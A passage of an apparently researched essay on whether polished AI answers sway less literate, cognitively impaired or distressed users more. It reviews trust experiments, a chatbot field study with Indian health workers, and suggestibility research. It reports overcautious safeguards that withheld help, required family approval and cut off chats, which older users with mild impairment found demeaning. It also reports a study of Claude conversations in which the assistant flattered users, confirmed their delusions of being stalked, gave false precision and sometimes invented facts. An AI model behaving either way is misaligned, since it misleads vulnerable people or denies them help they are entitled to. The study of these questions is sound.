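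Less literate participants may have found the accuracy figures hard to interpret. A similar gap appeared by numeracy, with high accuracy raising willingness to use the app by 19 points among people who were good with numbers and 10 points among those who were bad with them. Or less literate participants may have chosen more carelessly, and random choices shrink every effect towards zero. But Zhu and colleagues report no comparable gap by literacy in the effect of telling people that a clinician would oversee the app's results, which suggests that less literate participants were paying attention to at least part of the label.

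People who give less weight to a system's record may give more weight to something else, such as its style. The experiment didn't test this, because every label used the same plain format. It shows only that an honest statement of an assistant's accuracy may be least useful to the people who most need help deciding how much to trust it.

Presenting a chatbot as a doctor had the opposite pattern. *Bridging the health literacy gap through AI chatbot design* (2025) reports two experiments, with 327 and 241 people, who had a medical consultation with a chatbot that appeared as a bot, a male doctor or a female doctor. Both doctors gained more *cognitive trust* than the bot, roughly the belief that the chatbot is competent, and this increase was significant for people who rated their own health literacy low. The female doctor also gained more *emotional trust*, a feeling of comfort and security,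 but only from that group.

These experiments come closest to supporting the idea that unearned authority works better on less literate people. The extra trust in a chatbot that appears as a doctor rests on a medical degree it doesn't have. The paper presents the effect as a promising way to bring chatbots to people with low health literacy. It could equally be a warning, because a doctor's title would increase trust in wrong answers just as much as in right ones.

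Polished prose may not affect weak readers the way a medical title does, because they can take in the word "doctor" and a picture at once but have to read several sentences to notice good writing. The experiments also measured trust and the intention to use the chatbot again, so they don't show whether anyone accepted more wrong advice. In the Clemson study, whether the chatbot called itself Dr Sarah, Nurse Sarah or Nursing Student Sarah had no detectable effect on trust. That doesn't contradict the doctor effect, because every version had a medical title and all the participants were students.

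### Why health workers in Rajasthan trusted a chatbot

A field study in India offers some reasons why people trust a machine, which ratings and choices don't reveal. The reasons are in the words of users with much less schooling than most participants in experiments. In *ASHABot*, Ramjee, Meena and colleagues (2024) gave a WhatsApp chatbot to 20 ASHAs, community health workers who start with three to four weeks of training and mainly help mothers and young children. The chatbot used GPT-4 to answer questions in Hindi, drawing on a library of official guidelines and training material. The trial lasted three and a half months, and the researchers interviewed 18 of the workers after two months.

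Some of the workers had difficulty reading or typing Hindi. They typed only 251 of their 1,761 messages and recorded another 470 as speech. They sent the other 1,040 by tapping follow-up questions that the chatbot suggested. The workers found such questions hard to formulate themselves. Suggestions like these can help a person who lacks the words to ask for more detail. They are less likely to help her object, because the chatbot can't suggest a doubt she hasn't expressed.

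The workers trusted the chatbot mainly because they had tested it. They started with questions whose answers they knew, and when unsure they checked its replies against handbooks or with doctors or their supervisors. The replies passed these checks, so the workers gradually checked less. This is close to what Kitcher calls direct calibration, and the trust it produced was largely deserved. Two doctors on the research team gave samples of the chatbot's answers average accuracy scores of 85% and 94%. Still, the workers could test it only on subjects they already knew.

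The workers also trusted the chatbot for reasons that had little to do with its record. Its welcome messages named the state health ministry as a partner, and one worker believed that "whatever the government says is correct". The workers also had doubts about their supervisors. One recalled a supervisor who gave a deworming drug to a woman three months pregnant, although women generally get it in the sixth month. If the chatbot and a supervisor disagreed, the workers were more inclined to believe the chatbot. They also trusted it because it sometimes replied "I don't know", as it did to 16% of their clinical questions.

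These accounts rarely mention good prose, but they do mention detail. One worker who asked about low haemoglobin liked that the chatbot explained which foods to eat, whereas her supervisor would only give the target level and tell her to use the medicines. The detail may well have helped her understand. But Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations make people more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones, so a preference for detail can also mislead people.

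In a pilot, testers found the chatbot's Hindi too formal, calling it "too pure", and the team switched to a translation system whose Hindi the testers found somewhat easier. This fits the prediction that polish can make a text harder for its intended users. But the testers were staff of the partner organisation and the research team, so the health workers' own reaction to the purer Hindi is unknown.

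The workers sometimes rejected what they read. The most active user, who sent 555 messages, thought iron tablets should be taken at night, after food. The chatbot recommended the morning, on an empty stomach. She asked her supervisor, who agreed with her, and she kept her belief. She also rejected the chatbot's statement that her job included helping victims of violence get medical and legal aid. Ramjee and colleagues say the chatbot was right both times, so these are cases of underreliance despite fluent answers.

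Ramjee and colleagues conclude that some workers relied too much on the chatbot because they neglected to verify important information. But workers reported only two conflicts, and the chatbot was right in both. A worker who accepted a wrong answer would seldom have known it was wrong, so the interviews can't show how often this happened.

The study also bears on the claim that errors harm some users more than others, because workers passed the chatbot's answers on to patients. One worker told two women that a contraceptive injection doesn't cause infertility, and showed them the chatbot's answer. Both came for the injection the next morning. The same worker once played an answer aloud to 16 or 17 colleagues who had not tested the chatbot themselves, so a mistake could have spread well beyond the person who asked. But nobody followed the patients' health or compared them with the patients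 of better-educated workers.

The workers' faith in an official system resembles an earlier finding from India. In *Because AI is 100% right and safe*, Kapania, Siy and colleagues (2022) interviewed 32 people there and surveyed 459, of whom 79% said they accepted decisions by AI. They call this "AI authority", a legitimate power to influence what people do without adequate evidence of what the system can do, which is close to unearned authority. The study predates ChatGPT, so a modern assistant's polished prose can't explain the finding, but the technology's reputation may be enough to explain it.

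Kapania and colleagues contrast India with countries where people are more sceptical of AI. That contrast doesn't show that low literacy causes deference, because countries also differ in other ways, such as how people see technology and what other help they can get. To isolate the effect of literacy, researchers would have to compare people with more and less education in the same place. Ramjee and colleagues made no such comparison, and they interviewed only workers who had asked the chatbot at least ten questions, which excluded any who disliked it enough to stop before then.

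### Who is missing from the samples

About 35% of people in the United States have only a basic or below-basic knowledge of health, according to a figure cited by Biro and colleagues. Research on trust in AI includes few of these people.

| Study | Where participants came from | Participants with the least education or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Denecke and Gabarron | Online panel | 6 of 115 not confident with health information |
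| Biro and colleagues | One university | None without some university education |
| Zhu and colleagues | Online volunteer registry | 4 of 328 with high school or less |
| Sönmez | Public places in Istanbul | 25 of 350 with high school only, none with less |
| Ramjee and colleagues | Community health workers | 3 of 18 with less than tenth grade |

Online recruitment filters out weak readers at each step, because a person has to find the recruitment site, fill in a profile, read an invitation and a consent form, and work through pages of questions. Zhu and colleagues accepted only people who were proficient in reading and writing English, and 78% of those who gave their education had at least a bachelor's degree, so their "lower" health literacy group was low only relative to an educated sample. A person with truly low literacy who finishes such a study is probably unusually persistent or used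 to screens. Computer skills, which Yazan and colleagues considered as digital literacy, can make up for some difficulty with words.

Meeting people face to face doesn't solve the problem by itself. In Istanbul, fieldworkers approached people in community centres, public squares and places of education, and Sönmez chose one of the three districts for its lower incomes, yet 93% of participants reported an associate degree or more. People who couldn't read Turkish were ineligible, and those who read it badly had good reason to decline a long questionnaire from a stranger. The health workers in Rajasthan could take part with less schooling because they used voice messages and answered the researchers' questions aloud.

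Some studies also exclude people who read in a second language. Steyvers and colleagues accepted only native English speakers, and Rathi and colleagues left out people below advanced proficiency when they tested bilingual participants. Studies that include second-language readers may record too little about their proficiency. The questionnaire for *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of trust in research summaries, lists "Fluent" and "Native" as answers to a question about English proficiency. It describes "Fluent" as being able to communicate effectively in most situations, which someone could do and still miss a hedge.

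*LLM or Human?* also forbids participants to use a language model to form an impression of the text, which is reasonable because the researchers wanted people's own first reactions. But many second-language readers would normally ask a machine to translate or simplify a difficult passage, and then judge the machine's version. The experiment therefore measures how they read unaided, which may differ from how they read an assistant's answer at home.

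These gaps matter most if literacy has a larger effect at low levels than at high ones. Learning to read comfortably rather than haltingly may greatly change how a person takes a chatbot's reply, even if going from a bachelor's degree to a master's changes nothing. A sample of graduates would then show no relationship, and recruiting thousands more would only measure the difference between degrees more precisely.

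## Is the effect stronger for people with cognitive or language impairments?

Some people with cognitive impairments yield to a human questioner more readily than others do, so we might expect them to defer more to an AI assistant too. There is much less evidence that fluent or confident wording affects them more. In a small experiment, repeating a claim seemed to increase belief in it less for people with Alzheimer's disease than for other people. AI users with cognitive impairments have described in interviews the burdens safeguards place on them, but interviews can't measure how far polished prose sways them.

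Each condition affects a different part of an exchange. Aphasia mainly makes it hard to find and understand words, while dementia also weakens memory. Intellectual disability, a lifelong limitation in reasoning and everyday skills, can make it hard to judge whether a claim is plausible. Dyslexia makes reading slow and tiring for people of ordinary intelligence, so someone may stop at the second paragraph of the warfarin reply and miss the warning signs in the fourth.

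### Saying yes when in doubt

In the early 1980s, Carol Sigelman and colleagues asked people with intellectual disability pairs of opposite questions, such as whether they were usually happy and whether they were usually sad. Many answered yes to both. Psychologists call this *acquiescence*, a tendency to agree regardless of the question. *Questioning the answer* (2010), a paper on how staff and researchers question young people with intellectual disability, recounts that many people came to see acquiescence as a trait of the whole group.

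Later evidence is mixed. *Evaluating Acquiescence to Yes–No Questions in Fear Assessment* (Ramirez, 2005) compared 75 children with intellectual disability to 240 without and found no difference in how readily they said yes. *Responsiveness to self-report interview questions by adults with intellectual and developmental disability* surveyed 11,391 adults who used disability services in the United States. Interviewers judged that 62% answered the questions, understood them and responded consistently. The other 38% did not necessarily tend to say yes, since some may not have answered.

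The way people ask questions may explain some of the agreement. Mark Rapley and Charles Antaki studied test interviews and found that interviewers often rephrased a question after the person had answered it. Someone who hears the same question again may reasonably conclude that the first answer was wrong, and change it. Other interviewees held to their answers under pressure. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* similarly concludes that interviewers' own actions may contribute to errors that researchers had put down to acquiescence.

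This matters because assistants also ask yes-or-no questions. Suppose an assistant guesses what 100 users meant, gets 30 of them wrong, and asks each user "Is that right?" If the users answer accurately, they will correct all 30 mistakes, but if they always say yes, the assistant will go on to answer the wrong question in those 30 cases.

### Giving way to leading questions

Research on police interviews provides a more exact measure, the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale. A person hears a short story and answers 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. The interviewer then says that the person has made mistakes and asks all the questions again. One score counts the misleading suggestions the person accepts, and another counts the answers that change after the criticism.

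In *Differences in Immediate and Delayed Suggestibility Among Children With Dyslexia and Controls*, Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026) gave this test to 204 Italian children aged 9 to 16. The table shows the children's average scores, converted to percentages.

| | Children with dyslexia | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading suggestions accepted at first | 51% | 45% |
| Misleading suggestions accepted after criticism | 58% | 51% |
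| Answers changed after criticism | 31% | 24% |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. Children with dyslexia clearly changed more answers after criticism, but their acceptance of false suggestions rose by only about 8 points, compared with 6 for the other children. Many of their changes must therefore have been to answers other than the false suggestion.

Weaker memory, rather than dyslexia itself, may explain the difference. The interviewer read the story aloud, so the children didn't have to read it, but those with dyslexia still remembered about a third fewer details. Among children of the same age and sex who remembered equally well, those with and without dyslexia were about equally suggestible. Of the language tests, the best single predictor of suggestibility was how well a child could spot what was wrong with an absurd story, such as one about a man who had supposedly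 tied up his own hands and feet. A reader needs a similar skill to notice that the second paragraph of the warfarin reply can't be right.

Gudjonsson and colleagues report that intellectual disability has the strongest link with suggestibility. In earlier studies, people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder mostly said "don't know" instead of giving in, and autistic people without intellectual disability were no more suggestible than others of similar intelligence.

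Biondi, Mazza and colleagues (2020), in *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*, tested 172 Italians aged 55 and over and found that the oldest group was the most suggestible. They excluded anyone whose screening score suggested cognitive impairment, so the result concerns ordinary ageing, not dementia.

They also describe an experiment by Dukala and Polczyk that is closer to the question of style. The researchers assigned 83 younger and older adults to a friendly or an abrupt interviewer. With the friendly interviewer, older people accepted more misleading suggestions than younger people but changed about as many answers after criticism. With the abrupt one, they also changed more answers after criticism than younger people did. The interviewer's manner therefore seems to have affected older people more, at least in how often they changed their answers. But the effect came from abruptness,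 which assistants seldom show.

### How far a chatbot resembles an interviewer

According to Gudjonsson's model of suggestibility, people give in to a leading question when they are unsure of the answer, trust the questioner, and feel that they ought to know. Someone consulting an assistant often meets the first two conditions but usually not the third, because nobody expects the person asking the questions to know the answers.

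Social pressure is also weaker with an assistant than with an interviewer, who waits for a reply and can look disappointed. A user can close the app. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some saw the assistant as a nonjudgmental listener. Gudjonsson and colleagues accept that some people in suggestibility tests knowingly go along with the interviewer without believing the suggestion. People probably have less reason to do that with an assistant.

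In another way, an assistant has more influence than an interviewer. People taking the suggestibility test can check a false suggestion against the story, but a user who asks about warfarin may know nothing about the drug. An assistant's answer can also contain a false assumption, as a leading question does. If the assistant wrote "Since ibuprofen is one of the gentler painkillers, take it with food", a user might think about the food and accept the claim that ibuprofen is gentle.

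The interview research therefore gives good reason to expect more deference from some people with intellectual disability and from people with poor memory. It provides little evidence about the effect of polished prose, because the interviewers spoke ordinary sentences to everyone and nobody compared polished questions with clumsy ones.

### Remembering the claim and losing the warning

*Misattribution Errors in Alzheimer's Disease* (Mitchell, Sullivan and colleagues, 2006) compared how strongly the same cue affected 16 people with mild Alzheimer's, the most common cause of dementia, and 16 healthy people of the same age and education. Participants saw and heard obscure statements, such as that an ostrich egg takes four hours to hard-boil, and later judged whether the statements were true. In a second task, each statement came with a label, "true" or "false", which participants had to memorize.

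| Type of statement | Patients who judged it true | Healthy people who judged it true |
|---|---|---|
| New | 54% | 43% |
| Seen before, no label | 70% | 77% |
| Seen before, labelled true | 69% | 77% |
| Seen before, labelled false | 59% | 39% |

Having seen a statement before raised belief in it by 16 points among patients and 34 points among healthy people. The effect was smaller in patients, the opposite of what people worry about, though with so few participants the difference could be chance (p = 0.06). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) describes the effect of repetition as present in both clinical and typical populations, which doesn't rule out a difference in its size.

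The finding may not extend to well-written prose. Repetition works through memory, which Alzheimer's damages, so a patient may not find the statement familiar the second time. But a well-written paragraph is easy to follow whether or not the reader remembers seeing it before.

More worryingly, the labels had less effect on what patients believed. Healthy people believed statements labelled true more often than those labelled false, by 38 points. Among patients the gap was 10 points, and they believed more than half of the statements they had been told were false. Mitchell and colleagues advise carers to say only what is true. In their example, a patient who is told that the 59 bus won't take her to her sister's house and that she should take the 67 may later remember the 59 bus and her sister's house, but forget the "won't".

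An assistant that writes "Many people think ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but it isn't" could likewise leave someone with dementia remembering that the combination is safe, although the sentence is accurate. The person may also forget a hedge and remember a tentative claim as a definite one. But the patients in this experiment had only mild impairment and an average of 16 years of education, and they were judging trivia.

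### Aphasia and the form of an answer

People with aphasia differ too much for a general claim about their deference to mean much. One of the eleven people in the study by Mao and colleagues reported that he could speak only in some phrases and read only a few words, but had no difficulty understanding speech. A four-paragraph written reply would be nearly useless to him, whatever its tone, though he might follow it if it were read aloud. Three others reported no difficulty reading.

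Several of them wanted slow, short speech. One woman said it was hard to understand when people "say too much at once". A long, well-organized answer could be less convincing to someone like her than a short one, because she would lose track before the conclusion. She could also take away one sentence and miss the condition attached to it.

A man in Mao and colleagues' study caught the software's false summary of his trip to London, which is one sign of good error detection. But he was checking a statement about himself, and the researchers didn't test whether participants could spot a false medical claim.

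Other disabled users report both strong trust and strong distrust. Taheri and colleagues summarize earlier studies in which autistic workers described a language model as "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication, and others in which disabled people found models' output subtly offensive or condescending. These views come mostly from people without the conditions discussed here. Among the 12 participants in Taheri and colleagues' own study, only one reported a cognitive disability and one a speech or communication disability, and many were experienced with technology.

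### What users with cognitive impairment say about safeguards

*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account of AI use in this group. The researchers studied 45 people aged 60 or over with clinically diagnosed cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe). They interviewed 31 of them directly. Relatives or doctors described the other 14, including everyone with severe impairment. Participants used medical question-and-answer assistants, health apps, memory-training tools and companion chatbots. Many of these systems had built-in protections, which the researchers sorted into five kinds.

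| Safeguard | Example | What users objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what the AI says | Asked about dizziness, it lists possibilities and suggests a doctor | Too little help with minor questions |
| Human oversight | A relative must approve a change to a reminder | Loss of control over simple decisions |
| Keeping the user thinking | It asks whether he opened a certain drawer yesterday before he looks for his medicine | Tiring when every task has many steps |
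| Limits on the relationship | It ends long chats and suggests doing something else | Interrupts company they enjoy |
| Warnings and privacy controls | It announces that it is recording | Notices they can't interpret |

Some accounts describe deference directly. A system warned a 68-year-old woman with mild impairment to leave a matter to her family. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she said. She followed the warning without weighing the reasons for it, though in this case it told her to do less. A 70-year-old man asked an assistant for guidance, and it told him to show the answer to his daughter, who then told him what to do. Her oversight may have made him safer, but he was then relying on her instead of the assistant.

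None of the quoted users mentions good writing as a reason for trust. The man who asked about his dizziness got a hedged answer, and Meng and colleagues think this increased his trust, although he doesn't say so in the words they quote. A woman compared her diet app to a master who is uncertain about everything. Doctors were clearer about liking this caution, and one praised a system for admitting that it wasn't sure.

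The strongest complaints came from people with mild impairment. The man with the dizziness also said he could make some decisions himself but still had to consult his family: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." A 60-year-old man tried to change the time of a reminder and found that he needed a second person's face to unlock the setting. He wanted to chat with an AI like anyone else, and said this kind of care suffocated him. The protections had become a burden for one woman because they split tasks she could once manage into many steps.

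People with severe impairment seemed to accept the same protections. Their caregivers often operated the system for them, chose between options and told them what to do. One caregiver said of a patient, "She just does whatever she's told." In other cases, a doctor or relative checked the AI's suggestion before it reached the patient. Meng and colleagues suggest that people with mild impairment may have more opportunity to rely too much on AI, because they use it more often and act on its answers themselves.

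In a rare first-hand account, a 69-year-old man with moderate impairment said that he would once have been angry at such restrictions, but that he could feel his mind slowing, and "limited information is just right for me" now.

Meng and colleagues' interviews can't establish their claim that the severity of impairment is a "key moderating factor". The researchers had no comparison group without impairment, measured neither reliance nor accuracy, and didn't vary the wording of any answer. They can't separate the effect of severity from the effect of who was speaking, because people with mild impairment spoke for themselves while caregivers spoke for everyone with severe impairment. The researchers also removed caregivers' guesses about what patients felt. Fewer complaints from the severe group could mean that the protections suited them, that they couldn't express their objections, or that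 the method left the objections out. The researchers warn against treating the silence as satisfaction.

### The dignity of risk

The complaints about face recognition and family approval are part of an older argument about disability. Robert Perske popularized the phrase "the dignity of risk" in 1972, when he argued that overprotection deprives people with intellectual disability of a normal life. Adults without a diagnosis eat badly, trust doubtful advice and learn from some of their mistakes. Tanis and Lewis, whom Meng and colleagues cite, hold that people with cognitive disabilities should also be able to make choices and accept reasonable risks. On this view, an assistant that refuses to discuss a headache with anyone who has dementia treats the diagnosis as proof of what a person can't do.

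Safeguards can also do harm that is easy to overlook. A doctor can count a prevented bleed as a success, but nobody records a harm when a safeguard makes a man stop asking questions because he is tired of needing permission. Caregivers are poor judges of that harm because they are blamed when something goes wrong and don't experience the restriction.

Severe impairment is the hardest case for this view. A person's choice to take a risk deserves respect only if she has some idea of what might happen. Someone who can't remember a warning for five minutes hasn't chosen the danger she is exposed to, so leaving her alone with a persuasive AI assistant would be neglect, even if she never complained.

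A fluent wrong answer creates a similar problem for people with no impairment. The woman on warfarin who takes ibuprofen hasn't decided to risk a bleed, because the assistant has told her there is nothing to worry about. Respect for her choices is a reason to replace that false assurance with accurate information she can understand. The dignity of risk is therefore a much stronger argument against taking decisions away from people than against correcting what they read.

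The decision at stake also matters. The man of 60 could probably judge when he wanted his reminder, and a mistake would have done him little harm. He might need help, as most people would, to judge whether two drugs are safe together. A rule based on his diagnosis treats both decisions alike, while a rule based on the possible harm would let him choose the reminder time and still protect him in the decision about the drugs.

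How well oversight works also depends on who provides it. A doctor can check an assistant's suggestion against the patient's notes, but a daughter reading it on her father's phone may know no more about drug interactions than he does, and the polished reply may persuade her too. Her approval would then add little safety, and her father would still have lost the power to decide for himself.

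## Is the effect stronger for people in distress?

Distress may make people accept advice more readily, but the evidence is mixed, and little of it addresses whether fluent or confident wording affects distressed people more than others. The best-known experiments found that anxious people took more advice, even when it was bad, but two of the three authors say they lack the data needed to reproduce the results. In a large study of real conversations with Claude, signs of harm were more common when users seemed vulnerable. In conversations with those signs, flattery was more common than false claims to exact knowledge.

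### Anxiety and advice

*Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reports eight experiments with 79 to 189 people each. In the first, 102 students guessed strangers' weights from photographs. They then watched either a climbing accident from the film *Vertical Limit* or a documentary about fish, and could ask to see another person's guesses before revising their own. Of those who watched the accident, 90% asked for this advice, compared with 72% of those who watched the documentary.

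In most of the later experiments, participants wrote about either a time they had felt very anxious or how they usually spent their evenings, then estimated the value of coins in a jar. In two of these experiments, the researchers also told participants something about the adviser. The table shows the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted).

| Adviser | Neutral mood | Anxious |
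|---|---|---|
| Strangers' weights, no details given | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Coins, no details given | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Coins, right 80% of the time | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Coins, right 50% of the time | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Coins, paid for accurate answers | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Coins, paid if the participant guessed too high | 0.15 | 0.61 |

People in a neutral mood gave less weight to an adviser with a poor record or a conflict of interest, while anxious people gave every adviser about the same weight. This difference was clear for the adviser's record but weaker for the conflict of interest, where chance could explain it (p < 0.07).

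Gino and colleagues attribute the effect to low self-confidence. Anxiety also slowed people down on a test of attention, but the people it slowed most did not take more advice. Anger had the opposite effect to anxiety, making people more confident and less receptive to advice. Gino and Schweitzer (2008) had already found in *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* that anger reduced receptiveness and gratitude increased it. An angry user may therefore be harder to persuade than a calm one, even though anger, like anxiety, is a form of distress.

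These results need independent confirmation. According to Many Co-Authors, a website that six of Francesca Gino's collaborators created, Harvard University put Gino on leave in June 2023 after an 18-month investigation and asked for the retraction of four of her papers over concerns about data tampering. Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued the university. The anxiety paper is not one of the four, but Brooks and Schweitzer both report on the website that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of its eight experiments, and both answered "don't know" for the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results.

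There appears to be no direct replication. In the last experiment, a few minutes of writing raised the average weight of advice from 0.24 to 0.60, an effect large enough that another laboratory should be able to detect it easily. Brooks's text also describes anxious participants in the third experiment as less confident than the others, but gives their average confidence as higher (3.62 versus 3.00). The two figures may have been swapped.

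### Stress, low mood and time pressure

Cingl (2018), in *Social learning under acute stress*, used a harsher form of stress and found no effect. Some of the 140 participants gave a mock job interview before a committee and counted down from 4,578 in steps of 17, while the others did similar but undemanding tasks. Measurements of cortisol, heart rate and mood confirmed that the first group was considerably stressed. Everyone then saw some of the marbles a computer had drawn from one of two bags, along with other participants' guesses about which bag it was, and made their own guess. Stressed participants gave other people's guesses no more weight than unstressed participants did.

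This makes a general link between stress and deference less certain. It doesn't refute the anxiety experiments, because the participants saw other people's choices, which nobody had offered as advice, and could in principle work out the right answer with Bayes' rule. *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making* (Leon, Weidemann and colleagues, 2024) also found no significant overall link between symptoms of depression and how much advice 156 Australian adults took when estimating the number of coins in jars. However, these adults were not psychiatric patients, and the paper cites an earlier study that found more advice-taking among young adults with clinical depression.

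Experiments with AI advice have mostly used deadlines and money to create pressure. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 Americans to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task people do only slightly better than chance. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's verdict and answered again. The AI was wrong on half the reviews. For some reviews, participants had to answer correctly within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, and for others they lost money if they were wrong.

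Pressure made people less likely to keep a right answer when the AI contradicted it. It had no clear overall effect on how often they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. One participant wrote about the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

About a third of the participants also saw a short explanation of each verdict by ChatGPT, which could write one for either verdict on the same review. Without extra pressure, these explanations helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice; pressure cancelled this benefit. This comes close to testing whether fluent text affects people more under pressure, but it doesn't show that they found the text more persuasive. If they had, they should have accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice. Instead, with a time limit, people who saw the explanations accepted less of the right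 advice and more of the wrong advice.

Haduong and Smith didn't measure stress, and participants took only about 20 of their 30 seconds, so haste may explain the result. Other evidence on pressure is limited. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment with AI advice on pathology images, average reliance was 0.55 under time pressure and 0.49 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Those are simple averages, and chance might explain the gap. In the second experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, the risk of losing ten cents did not significantly change how often people declined to answer, but that risk is far less stressful than a panic attack.

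### Vulnerable users in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for distress in 1.5 million Claude conversations held between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, language models read the conversations and the researchers saw only ratings and summaries.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated the rest for three risks: that the conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user might be leaving moral judgments to Claude, and that the user might be letting Claude take personal decisions and actions. Opus also rated four conditions that might increase these risks: vulnerability, treating the AI as an authority, emotional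 attachment and dependence. Each rating had four levels, as these three examples show.

| Level | Risk of distorted beliefs | User's vulnerability | AI as an authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude is accurate and corrects mistakes | Stable, with good judgment and support | User disagrees freely |
| Mild | Claude flatters the user or lets a small error pass | Some stress, but coping | User occasionally defers to it as an expert |
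| Moderate | Claude supports doubtful beliefs or gives biased information | Acute distress, upheaval or impaired decision-making | User regularly puts its judgment above their own |
| Severe | Claude confirms delusions or makes up information | Acute crisis or immediate danger | User submits to it completely |

On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a "moderate" rating as agreeing with a "severe" one. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

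Severe problems were rare as a share of all conversations.

| What Opus found | Share of conversations | Approximate number in 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability | About 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 720 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 270 |

Opus looked for signs of actual distortion wherever the risk was moderate or severe, so the 720 conversations are not a subset of the 1,140. In some of the 720, users adopted a conspiracy theory that Claude had supported, then ended relationships or confronted people. In others, they sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The true figures may be higher, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to tell Claude.

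The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation carried at least a moderate risk. Among those risky conversations, signs of actual distortion also became more common as vulnerability rose. These signs were even more strongly associated with treating Claude as an authority and with emotional attachment than with vulnerability. However, the authority rating, which was meant to find users who called Claude "Master" or "mentor", also picked up users who made Claude call them master.

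### Flattery and false precision

To study how Claude might distort users' beliefs, Sharma and colleagues had Opus summarize 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion, then grouped similar summaries with a clustering algorithm. The most common mechanism was flattery, in which Claude endorsed what the user already believed. Some users thought relatives or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using phrases such as "CONFIRMED", "SMOKING GUN" and "100% certain". Users typically asked for more confirmation and built on each reply, so the story grew during the conversation.

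The next most common mechanism was *false precision*, giving exact details about something nobody can know. An assistant might tell a user that her former partner has a 70% chance of coming back. The figure leaves room for doubt, but it sounds calculated. Less often, Claude invented facts outright.

Confident language plays a part in both mechanisms. But in the stalking conversations the assistant also agreed with the users, and Sharma and colleagues didn't test confidence or agreement alone. "That does sound like surveillance" is fairly mild, but it could still harm someone who is already frightened. These users already believed they were being stalked, and the assistant's authority made that belief harder to give up. The woman on warfarin faces a different danger, because the false claim about ibuprofen comes from the assistant.

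In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of approving ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them regretted it. People may recognize a message they shouldn't have sent more easily than a false belief. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

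### Does distress cause the harm?

The vulnerability and harm ratings don't establish that distress makes people more susceptible to an assistant, partly because the same model assigned both from the same transcript. The two ratings also overlap by definition, because impaired decision-making counts as a sign of vulnerability. If a user writes that the police are reading her thoughts and Claude agrees, that one exchange can raise both ratings. She may also have held the belief long before she opened the app.

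Distressed people may also talk about riskier subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those on software. Suppose the rates are 8% and 1%, and that distress makes no difference within either subject. If 60% of distressed users' conversations are about relationships and the rest are about software, 5.2% will be risky. If the split for other users is 10% and 90%, 1.7% will be risky. Distressed users would then appear about three times as likely to have a risky conversation, only because of the subjects they discussed. Sharma and colleagues compare levels of vulnerability without separating the conversations by subject.

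Conversation length could have a similar effect. Many of the severe cases ran to dozens or hundreds of messages, and a longer conversation gives a user more time to reveal a crisis and Claude more chances to say something harmful.

The study is also of little help in understanding less articulate users, because nobody measured how well people expressed themselves. Someone who describes a bereavement, a debt and an abusive partner over 200 messages may be putting her distress into words very well. A man having a panic attack who types "cant breathe what do i do" and then closes the app gives the model much less information. The method probably finds the first person more easily than the second, although his difficulty with words is more relevant to the effect of polished language on less articulate users.

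Designers can take more care in these conversations before anyone knows the cause. If vulnerable users have more of the harmful conversations, better replies there would protect them even if they are no easier to persuade than anyone else. But the right remedy depends on the cause. A less confident tone would help only if a confident tone causes some of the harm, and it wouldn't stop an assistant from flattering the user.

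### Trust that rests on feeling understood

Distress may also change people's reasons for trusting an assistant. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Attitudes and Trust of Generative AI Chatbots for Social Anxiety Support*, surveyed 159 people and interviewed 17 about using chatbots to cope with social anxiety, an intense fear of other people's judgment. People with severe symptoms were more willing to use a chatbot and mainly valued feeling understood and not judged. People with milder symptoms cared more about accuracy and technical reliability.

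If this pattern is general, information about an assistant's accuracy may have the least influence on the people who are suffering most, because accuracy isn't their main reason for trusting it. The warmth that Yazan and colleagues tested might influence them more. But Wang and colleagues asked about attitudes and didn't test whether anyone accepted wrong answers. They recruited through a university and by word of mouth, and included people who were simply interested in chatbots for social anxiety. Long-term social anxiety also differs from a sudden crisis, since someone who dreads parties may be calm when typing to a machine at home.

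Her preference can also be reasonable. A chatbot may be the only place where she can practise a difficult conversation without being judged. Some participants with long experience of therapy preferred a chatbot to a bad therapist.

### What a calm reply can offer

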